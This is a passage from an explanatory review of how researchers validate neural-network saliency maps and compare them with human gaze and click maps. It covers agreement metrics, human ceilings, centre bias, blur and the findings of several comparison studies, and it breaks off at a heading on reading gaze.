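Many people who use these methods don't know how to check them. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of the respondents, 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, and they named 16 techniques. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility. Only 38.2% had run sanity checks, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but the answers suggest untested maps are common.

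For a comparison with people, the following order puts the cheapest checks first.

1. Run an edge detector on the same pictures and score its output against the human data. If the edges agree with people as well as the network's map does, the agreement is no evidence about the network.
2. Randomise the network's weights, compute the maps again and score them against the human data too. The method fails if the maps barely change, or if the random network matches people about as well as the trained one. For signed maps, repeat the check with and without absolute values.
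3. Compute maps for two categories in the same picture, such as "horse" and "person". If they are nearly identical, the map can't support a claim about either category in particular.
4. Hide regions in order of their scores, using at least two ways of filling the holes, and include random maps. If hiding high-scoring regions does no more damage than hiding random ones, the map is probably unfaithful. If the random maps show a gap between the two directions, the fault lies in the test. If the best saliency method changes with the filling, the test hasn't settled which one to trust.
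5. Train a copy of the network on pictures in which a planted mark gives away the answer, and confirm by removing the mark that the network uses it. A method that still highlights the animal would miss a real shortcut as well.
6. Change the region on which the study's main claim depends and measure the output. If the answer stays the same, the region was not necessary for it, although the network may have had a second feature to fall back on. Changing both features together can reveal this.

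## Scoring agreement between human and network maps

Once a saliency map has passed these checks, a researcher can compare it with a human importance map of the same picture. Each map has one number per pixel, and an agreement score reduces the two maps to a single number. Most of these scores are standard in research on gaze prediction, where programs predict which parts of a picture people will look at. Researchers in that field also call these predictions saliency maps, although the predictions estimate where people will look rather than what influenced a classifier.

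### Six scores for the same horse

Suppose a photograph of a horse has only four regions, and each map divides a total of 1 among them.

| Region | People | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Legs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Body | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Map A ranks the regions in the same order as people do, but its values are spread more evenly. Map B is zero on the legs, which people rank second.

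The next table scores both maps against the human one, with *P* for the network's values and *H* for people's. NSS and AUC use individual fixations, so suppose people made 20 fixations in the same proportions: 12 on the head, 4 on the legs, 3 on the body and 1 on the grass.

| Score | Calculation | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Σ(*P* − mean *P*)(*H* − mean *H*) / √(Σ(*P* − mean *P*)² × Σ(*H* − mean *H*)²) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
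| Spearman correlation | The Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1 | 0.4 |
| Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) | Average over fixations of (*P* − mean *P*) / standard deviation of *P* | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that *P* is higher at a fixation than at a place picked at random, counting ties as half | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Histogram overlap | Σ min(*P*, *H*) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence | Σ *H* ln(*H*/*P*) | 0.08 | infinite |

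Identical maps have a correlation and an overlap of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. Chance level is 0 for NSS and the correlations, and 0.5 for AUC. Three of the six scores don't distinguish map A from map B, while Spearman correlation and KL divergence differ sharply between them.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, explain such disagreements by how each score treats two kinds of error: high values where people didn't look, and low values where they did. Pearson correlation treats both errors alike, so a low correlation doesn't show which one occurred. Overlap falls more when the map misses a region that people used. KL divergence penalizes such misses even more heavily, and a single zero where people looked makes it infinite. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant. With the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues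 use, map B scores 6.7.

NSS falls when a map has high values in many places where nobody looked, but AUC hardly changes as long as the values at fixated places are higher still. In a table in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), one gaze predictor, Clueify, scored slightly better than another, SalFBNet, on AUC (0.881 against 0.877) but far worse on NSS (1.49 against 2.47).

Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of pixel values, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. But it weights every pixel equally, so in a photograph that is mostly grass, the score depends heavily on how the two maps rank patches of grass that hardly anyone looked at.

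Some metrics can score a map of one person's fixations below a blank map. On 300 photographs, Bylinskii and colleagues scored a map made from one viewer's fixations and a map that marked the middle of the picture. The single viewer's map did better on NSS, at 1.65 against 0.92, but worse on overlap, at 0.38 against 0.45. On KL divergence, where lower is better, it scored 6.19, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform grey map. Each viewer made only four to six fixations in two seconds, so most of a single viewer's map is zero.

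They recommend NSS or Pearson correlation for general use, and KL divergence for programs that output real probabilities. A classifier's saliency map is not a probability forecast, so NSS or Pearson correlation suits it better. The choice of score changed which model ranked first in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), which asked models to list the important locations in 33 images. Gemini Pro matched people best on three scores, and GPT-4o did on the fourth, KL divergence. A study should therefore report at least two scores that treat errors differently.

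### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so a correlation of 0.25 could be poor or excellent depending on how well a second group of people would have done. Researchers therefore divide a network's score by the human ceiling. They usually compute the ceiling in one of two ways:

- For a pairwise ceiling, they correlate the maps of every pair of participants and average the results.
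- For a split-half ceiling, they correlate the average maps of two random halves of the group, as in the Clicktionary study, and average the results over many random splits.

Split-half values are higher because averaging cancels out individual quirks. If two single maps correlate at *r* and each half contains *n* people, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts a split-half correlation of

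*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.272 and 13 people in each half, this gives 0.83. The people and their fixations are the same, but the ceiling has tripled. (The formula assumes that people's quirks are unrelated, and it was made for Pearson correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.)

A network can score above the pairwise ceiling because each participant's map contains quirks that nobody else shares, and the network can leave them out. Under the same assumptions, a perfect map of what people have in common would correlate with single participants' maps at √0.272 = 0.52, almost twice the pairwise ceiling. A network at 100% of the pairwise ceiling therefore predicts a participant's map about as well as another person's map does, but still has considerable room to improve.

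### How similar correlations become 38% and 88.8%

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared image classifiers with ClickMe maps. They averaged the human maps for each picture, computed the Spearman correlation with each network's map, and divided by a split-half ceiling of 0.66. Their best network, apart from those they had trained to match people, reached 38%. Its raw correlation was therefore about

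0.38 × 0.66 = 0.25

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, compared image-captioning networks with people's fixations. They correlated each network map with each participant's own map, and their ceiling was pairwise. Before averaging, they applied the Fisher transformation, which stretches high correlations so that averages behave better:

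*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

When participants described where somebody in the photograph was directing their attention, the best network's correlation was 0.243 and the ceiling was 0.272. The transformation turns these into 0.248 and 0.279. Their ratio is 0.889, which matches the published 88.8% apart from rounding. Dividing the untransformed correlations would give 89.3%, so the transformation makes little difference when correlations are this low.

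The raw correlations are almost equal, at 0.25 for the classifier and 0.243 for the captioning network. Their scores of 38% and 88.8% differ almost entirely because the correlations were divided by different ceilings. With the ceilings swapped, the classifier would have scored 92% and the captioning network 37%.

Those swapped figures aren't meaningful either, because a ceiling has to match the way the network was scored. A network usually correlates better with a group average than with single people. Under the same assumptions as before, the captioning network's predicted correlation with the average of the 27 people who did this task is 0.44. Dividing by the predicted split-half ceiling of 0.83 gives 53%. So the same network and people could plausibly produce either 89% or 53%.

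Percentages of a human ceiling aren't comparable across studies. Even split-half ceilings differ if one study had more people per picture than the other. A study should publish the raw correlation, the ceiling, the number of people behind each map and the formula, so that readers can at least recalculate the percentage.

### Centre bias

One likely reason for centre bias is that photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Because of this bias, a map that marks the centre of every picture can score well against human maps without containing any information about the picture.

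Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested four deep networks trained on recorded human gaze and two older programs that use only image statistics such as contrast. She used regression to find out what determined their maps. The main influence on the deep networks' maps was distance from the centre of the image, while the older programs responded mainly to local differences in brightness.

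In the study, 2,993 US adults looked at 83 news images at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. For the raw AUC score, Sirotkina drew the comparison places from anywhere in the image. For the centre-corrected score, also called shuffled AUC, she drew them from places where people had looked in other images. Those places are also mostly central, so marking the middle does not raise a map's score.

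| Map | Raw AUC | Centre-corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Blank map that marks the centre | 0.715 | 0.502 |
| DeepGazeIIE (trained on gaze) | 0.692 | 0.534 |
| UNISAL (trained on gaze) | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| Spectral Residual (image statistics only) | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Map built from other viewers' gaze | 0.735 | 0.547 |

The blank map had a higher raw score than all six programs. After the correction, it came last, and DeepGazeIIE and UNISAL swapped ranks. Webcams measure gaze coarsely, but the blank map still had the highest raw score among the tenth of viewers whose recordings were most precise. On a set of laboratory recordings, it scored 0.828, below the four networks' 0.878 to 0.905. However, three of those networks had been trained on that set, which makes their scores there less impressive.

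For classifiers, the simplest control is to average the human maps of many pictures and score that average against each picture's own human map. Fel and colleagues did this with ClickMe, and only 42 of their 84 networks beat the average map. The other 42 matched people no better than a single map used for every picture, so their agreement with the human maps is not evidence that they recognise objects the way people do.

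An average fixation map should leave out the picture it is scored on. For each photograph, Christian and colleagues averaged the fixations from the other 199 in their set. When people described the whole scene, this map reached 94% of the human ceiling, compared with 89% for the best of the four networks the team had trained.

They then computed partial correlations, which measure how well two maps agree once the centre map has accounted for what it can:

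partial *r* = (*r*ₙₕ − *r*ₙ꜀*r*ₕ꜀) / √((1 − *r*ₙ꜀²)(1 − *r*ₕ꜀²))

The letters n, h and c stand for the network, human and centre maps. The best network's maps correlated at about 0.22 with the human maps and 0.55 with the centre map, and the human maps correlated with the centre map at 0.23. The formula gives about 0.12, close to the published average of 0.109. Part of people's agreement with one another also comes from the centre, so Christian and colleagues recomputed the ceiling in the same way. The network's score fell from 89% to 54%. The score for GBVS, an older contrast-based program whose maps were almost identical to the centre map, fell from 92% to 21%.

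Networks that learn from human maps need a further control, because they can improve their scores by learning where people usually look. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained one copy of a vision transformer on human maps and another on the same maps paired with the wrong pictures. The second copy could still learn centre bias, but not which parts of a particular picture matter. The first copy matched people better than the second on all five scores, so centre bias alone can't explain its improvement.

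Centre corrections can also remove real agreement, for example when both maps are high in the middle of an image because people and the network both use a horse there. Bylinskii and colleagues note that shuffled AUC scores a map with a realistic centre bias lower than one that favours the edges. A study should therefore report scores with and without the correction. Where possible, the centre map should come from the study's own human data, since *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* found that a simple bell-shaped bump describes the bias poorly in many datasets.

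Subtracting the score of a program that always looks at the centre can leave a number that is hard to interpret. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, studied networks that look at one small part of a picture after another. Their combined score subtracts the centre program's results and adds a small bonus for human-like movement. The network with the best combined score had an NSS of 0.401, while the centre program had an NSS of 1.145. Their human reference compared each person's sequence of fixations with itself, so it is the score of a perfect copy, which no second person could be expected to reach.

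### Resolution and blur

A saliency map can be much coarser than a record of fixations, which can fall anywhere in a picture. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 45 people who viewed 420 photographs of objects, and computed Grad-CAM maps for three networks. Two were versions of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. The third was vNet, whose units cover increasingly large areas of the picture from layer to layer, roughly as in the human visual system.

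They first compared the highest point of each Grad-CAM map with where people looked during their first 150 milliseconds inside the picture. In the late layers, these high points could fall only on a grid of 7 by 7 positions for ResNet18 and 4 by 4 for vNet. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the 7-by-7 grid has a position at the exact centre, but the nearest position on the 4-by-4 grid is about 40 pixels away. If a person looked at the exact centre, ResNet18 could therefore match them exactly while vNet would be off by at least that distance. This could make vNet seem less human-like for reasons unrelated to how it recognises objects.

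van Dyck and colleagues dealt with this by dividing every picture into 16 equal blocks and counting how often people's average fixation and the network's high point fell in the same block. The two matched in 17.14% of pictures for vNet and 11.67% for the ResNet18 trained on the same images. Those percentages correspond to 72 and 49 of the 420 pictures. Choosing blocks at random would give 6.25%.

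They concluded that vNet's priorities are more like people's. The blocks make the resolutions equal, but random choice is too easy a baseline because nearly all the average fixations fell in the central blocks. If those fixations were spread evenly over the four central blocks, a program that always chose one of the four would match about 25% of the time and beat both networks. vNet also chose central blocks more often than ResNet18 did, so its advantage could come from centre bias. A score for an average human map would have helped to settle this.

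Blur has a similar effect. Researchers blur human fixations to allow for measurement error and because people see clearly a little way around the point they fixate. If they leave the network's map sharp, the score falls even when both maps peak in the same place. Bylinskii and colleagues found that overlap is especially sensitive to differences in blur and reaches its maximum only when both maps are equally blurred.

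Christian and colleagues tested ten blurring widths and no blur. Each network's best width raised its agreement with people by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human ceiling. The ranking of the four networks stayed the same, but one rose from 60.3% to 74.7% with no change to the network itself. A ten-point gap between two studies could therefore come entirely from differences in blurring.

One solution is to reduce both maps to the coarser resolution and blur them equally. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) instead fitted the best blur and centre bias for each gaze predictor before comparing them, so that no predictor could score higher merely because its maps were already smooth or central. Enlarging a map adds no information. A 14-by-14 map stretched to 224 by 224 pixels still has only 196 separate values, so a significance test that treats its 50,176 pixels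 as independent observations will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. The test should compare results across pictures or people.

### Choosing a layer or an attention head

A network can supply many candidate maps. Molmo, one of the two large vision-language models that Christian and colleagues used for comparison, has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, so it produces 784 maps per picture. If a researcher scores them all against human maps and reports the best, some of the agreement will be due to chance. Suppose none of the 784 heads were related to human gaze and each head's average score had an independent random error of about 0.01. The best head would still score about 0.03.

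Cross-validation removes this advantage by using different pictures to choose the head and to score it. Christian and colleagues divided their 200 photographs into five groups of 40. They chose the head that matched people best on four groups, scored it on the fifth, repeated this until each group had been left out once, and averaged the five scores. They chose the blurring width in the same way.

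In their study, luck mattered little. For the networks they had trained themselves, all five rounds selected the same head, and choosing and scoring on the same pictures would have raised a correlation by at most 0.003. With 20 pictures instead of 200, the random errors and the risk of an inflated correlation would be about three times as large. Researchers who also claim that their result holds for new viewers should choose the head using data from one group of people and score it using data from another.

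Choosing a layer requires the same care. In van Dyck and colleagues' study, the high points of the networks' maps matched human fixations most often in the early layers, less often in the middle ones, and more often again in the late ones. Early layers respond mainly to simple features such as edges and colours, while late layers are closest to the network's answer, so a researcher who wants to explain that answer has a reason to choose a late layer before seeing any human data.

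Cross-validation also can't equalize the number of candidate maps. A network with 784 heads has more chances to contain a map that really resembles human gaze than a network with one head. A good score shows that one of its heads matches where people look, but that head may have little effect on the output. Researchers can test this by switching the head off and running the network again.

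## What comparisons of human and network maps have found

The main comparison studies all report some agreement between human and network maps. They differ on which networks agree best with people, and on whether agreement has improved as networks have become more accurate. The choice of saliency method affects both answers.

### Six human measures on 25 photographs

In 2021, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, compared networks with an unusually wide range of human data. They ran 79 experiments with 7,810 participants, but used only 25 photographs. Six kinds of human map covered each photograph:

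- In a rating task, people judged how recognisable small circular patches of the picture were.
- In a change task, people saw a red dot on the picture, saw the picture again a second later, and said whether the dot had moved.
- In a memory task, each person reproduced a dot's position from memory, and the next person had to remember that new position. Over 20 steps, the accumulated errors show which landmarks bias people's memory.
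- An existing eye-tracking dataset supplied three more maps, from people who viewed the picture freely, searched for a named object, or looked for whatever stood out.

These tasks gave quite different maps. The three fixation maps correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86, but with the memory maps at only 0.14 to 0.17. Langlois and colleagues therefore also computed a combined map, a weighted sum of the six with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of what they share.

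They then computed saliency maps for networks of several designs, trained to recognise either objects or scenes. The table shows how well each family of methods matched the combined human map.

| Source of the network's map | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation and two variants | 0.51 |
| Attention modules built into the network | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM and two related methods | 0.27 |

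The best match, 0.71, came from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple convolutional network, using a version of guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of each picture. Choosing the amount of blur on half the pictures and scoring the other half gave nearly the same peak, so the choice of blur did not inflate this figure. The saliency method explained 35.9% of the variation in agreement, the network's design 25.3%, and the training set 1.5%.

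Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so the maps' agreement with people may have little to do with what a network has learned. Two results from the comparison with people fit this explanation. Maps from networks trained on objects and from networks trained on scenes agreed with people almost equally well. The networks' maps also predicted the human data only about as well as two older programs that detect visually distinctive regions and use no information about objects.

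Neither result is conclusive, because networks trained on different pictures may learn similar features. Maps from networks with random weights would have been a more direct test, but the main paper does not include any. The correlation of 0.71 is therefore good evidence that the method finds regions people care about, but it is weak evidence about what AlexNet learned.

Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the regions highlighted by the maps help people recognise pictures. They multiplied a greyscale copy of each picture by a network's map, which darkened the low-scoring regions, and showed people the result for 200 milliseconds. The highlighted regions did help. People recognised more pictures when the map came from the same picture than when it came from a different one, and they did best with guided backpropagation maps. An edge detector's maps might well have produced the same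 result, though, because they show the object's outline.

In the reverse test, the researchers masked pictures with human maps and gave them to the networks. Every kind of human map preserved the networks' original answers better than a map of the same kind from another picture. Because this experiment needs no saliency method, it is the better evidence that networks can use the regions people find important. But a map from another picture is easy to beat, since it will often hide the object.

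### Agreement and accuracy in 84 networks

Fel and colleagues asked whether networks have become more like people as they have become more accurate. They chose the plain gradient as their saliency method because they could apply it to all 84 networks in the same way, without adjusting any settings.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network of middling accuracy, had the highest agreement with the ClickMe maps, at 38% of the human ceiling. ConvNext, the most accurate network in the study, correctly classified 85.8% of ImageNet pictures, but its agreement was only 22% of the ceiling. BagNet-33 had the same agreement with an accuracy of 63%. People tended to mark animals' faces and the parts that make objects usable, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. Comparisons with Clicktionary maps showed a similar pattern.

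Fel and colleagues concluded that networks have been trading human-like strategies for accuracy, but part of this pattern follows from how they drew it. They traced the frontier of the results, meaning the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement with people. Agreement falls as accuracy rises along any such frontier. Every network more accurate than DenseNet121 also had to show lower agreement, because DenseNet121 had the highest. The informative finding is that the best match came from a network of middling accuracy and that none of the many more accurate ones equaled it. Half of the networks also failed to beat a single average human map, so the study compares degrees of fairly poor agreement.

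### How much of the object people and networks need

Agreement about regions leaves open how an observer uses them, so Fel and colleagues added a speeded test with 199 participants. The pictures came from Clicktionary, half of them showing animals and half showing objects such as trucks and airliners. A program started at the pixel that Clicktionary players had found most important and revealed a connected region around it, covering between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. Scrambled texture filled the rest of the picture. People saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had 150 more to answer "animal" or "not animal". (The supplement gives a limit of 650 milliseconds in one place.)

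The researchers gave the networks the same pictures and counted an answer as "animal" if the highest-scoring of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal. For people and for each network, they plotted accuracy, relative to accuracy on intact pictures, against the share of important pixels visible. A network matched people if its curve rose in the same way as theirs. Again, the more accurate networks tended to match less well. An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the object than people did to reach the same relative accuracy.

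The best match was BagNet-33, which is puzzling if the test measures how people put features together, because BagNet-33 can't relate distant parts of the picture. Perhaps people also rely on local details when they have half a second. Or perhaps the curves can't distinguish the two strategies. A curve shows how quickly accuracy rises as more of an object appears, but an observer who needs both the eye and the ear to recognize a dog could produce much the same curve as one who needs only the nose or the paws.

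The networks ranked differently on the three human datasets. In *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the paper, Fel, Felipe and colleagues correlated the networks' scores on each pair of tests. Among networks not trained on human maps, agreement with ClickMe and agreement with Clicktionary correlated at 0.77. Agreement with ClickMe and performance on the speeded test correlated at 0.51. For Clicktionary and the speeded test, the correlation was 0.21 and not significant, even though both used the same pictures. A network that relies on the same regions as people may therefore need more or less of those regions than people do.

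### Does the decline depend on the saliency method?

Plain gradient maps are speckled, so a more accurate network might score lower on similarity to human maps only because its own maps are noisier. Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine speckle. The trade-off between accuracy and similarity remained, so noise at the finest scale can't explain it.

The ranking of networks depends on the choice of map. The vision transformer's attention rollout maps correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.393, whereas its gradient maps had reached 28.7% of the ceiling, a raw correlation of about 0.19. Even if the 0.393 is already a share of the ceiling, it is slightly above DenseNet121's 38%. The transformer therefore looks worse than DenseNet121 with gradients but at least as good with rollout. This doesn't show that rollout is right, because its maps are smooth,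 which tends to raise agreement, and they don't depend on the category.

Another objection is that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label, and that some labels are wrong. Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that recent gains in accuracy come at least partly from shortcuts specific to ImageNet. If so, the decline would result from optimising for this one test, and networks trained for other tasks, such as tracing the outlines of objects, might agree with people better.

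Three years later, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, returned to the question with hundreds of networks and smoothed gradients. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture. Five people had also been tested on most of these pictures. 111 of the networks were within the human range of accuracy, and four were above it.

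Agreement with ClickMe again rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. This time it peaked at an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50, a network that learned from pictures altered to fool it, rather than at DenseNet121. Adversarial training may lead a network to use more human-like features. It also makes the output less sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels, which can produce cleaner gradient maps, and these may account for some of the higher agreement.

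The amount of training data and the training method helped to predict agreement between human and network maps among the less accurate networks, but none of the design choices that Linsley and colleagues examined did so among the more accurate ones. They suggest that methods that raise accuracy no longer have much to do with what makes a network human-like.

The strongest support comes from brain responses in monkeys rather than saliency maps, so the faults of gradient maps can't explain it. Across the same networks, the ability to predict responses in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, also rose with accuracy and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on the test with several labels, predicted these responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

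The decline in agreement therefore still appears with a different human dataset, a much larger sample and smoothing. But the evidence from maps comes from one overlapping group of researchers and from closely related gradient methods. The only clearly different method is rollout, which they report for only one design. An independent comparison using occlusion or random masks would be more informative than another set of gradients. Until then, the results better support a claim about the gradient maps of ImageNet classifiers than one about visual strategies in general.

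### The effect of what a network learns to do

Comparisons across many networks can't isolate what makes one more human-like, because the networks differ in design, size and training data all at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held those constant and varied only the training goal. A discriminative network learns which category is likely given a picture, and a generative network learns which pictures are likely in the first place. The two goals add up to learning how likely each combination of picture and category is:

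log *p*(picture, category) = log *p*(category | picture) + log *p*(picture)

The researchers trained eleven versions of one design, varying the weight on the generative term from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Agreement with ClickMe was highest at a weight of 0.3. In five other comparisons with people, including judgements of gloss and of how similar two image patches look, the best weight was also between the two extremes, mostly at 0.5 or 0.6.

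This is good evidence that the training goal affects agreement even when the network design and the pictures stay the same. The scores can't be compared with those of Fel and colleagues, though, because the networks worked on a version of each picture that another network had compressed to save computing time. The saliency maps had to pass through that second network's decoder to reach the pixels. Chang Ortega and colleagues checked that compression alone did not produce the advantage, but the maps still depend on the compression.

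The training goal seems to matter for attention weights too. *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) compared transformers' attention with people's eye movements. According to Christian and colleagues' summary, the attention resembled human gaze after self-supervised training, but not when the same design had learned to classify labelled pictures. Self-supervised training uses unlabelled pictures, and a network may learn, for example, by filling in hidden parts of them.

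The resemblance may hold for only some of a network's heads, as the phrase "distinct head clusters" in the title suggests. The result also seems to conflict with Linsley and colleagues' finding that no self-supervised method has yet produced a better model of primate vision. Both findings could be true, since the first concerns attention weights and gaze, while the second concerns clicks, gradients and nerve cells.

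### Training networks to match human maps

If networks don't develop human-like maps by themselves, researchers can train them to. The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced, rewards a network for classifying pictures correctly and for having gradient maps that resemble the ClickMe maps. Training minimises

loss = classification error + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖*N*ᵢ⁺ − *H*ᵢ⁺‖² + λ₂ Σ θ²

*N*ᵢ is the network's gradient map at scale *i*, and *H*ᵢ is the human map at the same scale. The program rescales both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then replaces negative values with zero, as the plus sign indicates, so only regions of above-average importance count. Comparing the maps at several scales, from fine to coarse, helps because people's brush strokes are not precise to the pixel. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms matter.

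The vision transformer's agreement with ClickMe rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. The scores come from pictures the networks had not trained on, so the networks had not just memorised the human maps.

The training rewarded high ClickMe scores, so harmonized networks might have learned to produce suitable gradients without adopting the human strategy. Some of the gain could also come from learning where people usually click. Training a copy on shuffled ClickMe maps would show how much. The speeded test is more informative because the training did not reward performance on it, and the harmonized transformer matched people on it much better than the ordinary one did. Linsley and colleagues add that harmonized networks better predict the responses of monkeys' nerve cells.

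The rollout maps hardly changed, correlating with ClickMe at 0.38 after harmonization and 0.393 without it. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the harmonizer changes how the transformer turns information into a decision, not how it allocates attention. This interpretation would fit the speeded test. But a study using rollout would have found no benefit from the harmonizer.

Knights trained a vision transformer's attention rollout directly to match human maps from SALICON, which record mouse movements as a proxy for fixations. Only the weights that compute attention, about a third of the total, could change during training. The loss pushed the rollout map towards the human map and penalised any change in the class token, which determines the network's answer.

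The trained network gave more weight to people and animals, as the human maps do. It also slightly favoured small objects over large ones, whereas the original network favoured large ones. Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on corrupted versions of its pictures, and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of objects in unusual positions and settings.

Knights acknowledges that the network may simply have learned to copy the human maps, but argues that the switch from large to small objects counts against this, partly because the training never explicitly rewarded the switch. This argument is weak because the human maps already favour small objects, so a network that copied them would show the same switch. The switch was also small, from a difference of −0.007 to one of +0.009, compared with +0.030 for people. Accuracy did not change, but this is roughly what one would expect, since the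 training penalised changes to the class token. The network may now have a more human-like attention map and still recognise objects much as it did before.

The harmonizer changed a transformer's gradients but not its rollout, so anyone claiming that training has made a network "more human-like" needs to say which map they used.

When Knights tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50 using Grad-CAM, agreement fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. He suggests that transformers are better suited to this training because their attention is a separate component. But Fel and colleagues successfully harmonized a ResNet-50, so convolutional networks can learn from human maps. The results may differ because of the saliency method, the smaller set of human maps, or Knights's decision to retrain only the last block of layers.

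### Captioning networks and two tasks

People look at different parts of a picture depending on what they want to know. Christian and colleagues used this to compare four captioning networks with the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. Of the 49, 22 described the scene (the Describe task) and 27 said what somebody in the picture was paying attention to (the Social task).

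A captioning network has an encoder, which processes the picture, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. Christian and colleagues combined two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older design that carries a running memory from word to word). All four networks learned from the same captions with the same settings. The maps are the decoder's attention weights over the picture, averaged over the words of the caption.

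The table gives each network's agreement with people as a percentage of the human ceiling. "Corrected" scores control for centre bias. The last column shows the correlation between a network's maps for the two tasks.

| Encoder and decoder | Social | Describe | Social, corrected | Describe, corrected | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% | 0.745 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% | 0.767 |
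| CNN and transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% | 0.344 |
| ViT and transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% | 0.349 |

The type of decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement, and the type of encoder explained 9%. The LSTM's advantage also held on five other agreement scores. After the correction for centre bias, the LSTM was still ahead in all four comparisons, although one difference was no longer significant.

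The encoder result is less certain. Before the correction, the CNN beat the ViT with either decoder. After it, the two were almost level with an LSTM on the Social task, and the ViT was ahead on the Describe task. Some of the CNN's apparent advantage therefore came from a preference for the middle of the picture. The transformer decoders were also larger than the LSTMs and had four layers instead of one, so Christian and colleagues caution that size could account for some of the difference between decoders.

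The LSTM networks matched people best on where to look but spread their attention almost evenly. The researchers converted each map's entropy into an effective number of patches, out of 196. People's fixations covered about 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. The transformer decoders' maps covered between 91 and 148, and the LSTMs' about 195. An LSTM can therefore rank the patches much as people do while giving them nearly equal weight. Replacing its attention weights with equal ones would show whether the ranking affects the caption.

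The LSTM networks also seemed to change their maps too little between tasks. Their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.658 for people. But the human figure compares two different groups of people, and individual quirks lower it, whereas a network's maps contain no such noise. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Estimating these with the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.91 for the Social maps and 0.88 for the Describe maps, so the corrected correlation is

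0.658 / √(0.91 × 0.88) ≈ 0.74

This rough estimate suggests that the LSTM networks may change their maps about as much as people do. It would also make the transformer decoders, at about 0.35, even less human-like in this respect, because they change their maps far more.

In the Social task, a simple map that marked every person in the photograph did better than any of the networks, reaching 98% of the ceiling, or 92% after the correction. Agreement with gaze in this task is therefore weak evidence that a network identifies what somebody is attending to, because detecting people is enough to produce high agreement.

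Before the correction, the large vision-language model Molmo looked similar to the best small network. Afterwards it was clearly ahead, at 78% in the Social task and 89% in the Describe task. Size alone doesn't explain Molmo's lead, because the slightly larger Qwen3.5 fell to 54% and 32%.

Christian and colleagues also used the maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs in a scanner. The choice of encoder affected how well the maps predicted brain activity, but the choice of decoder made no overall difference. With a CNN encoder, the transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the LSTM did, so the network that best matched people's gaze did not best match their brain activity. However, the tasks differed, as the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each picture and said whether they had seen it before.

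### Gaze during reading

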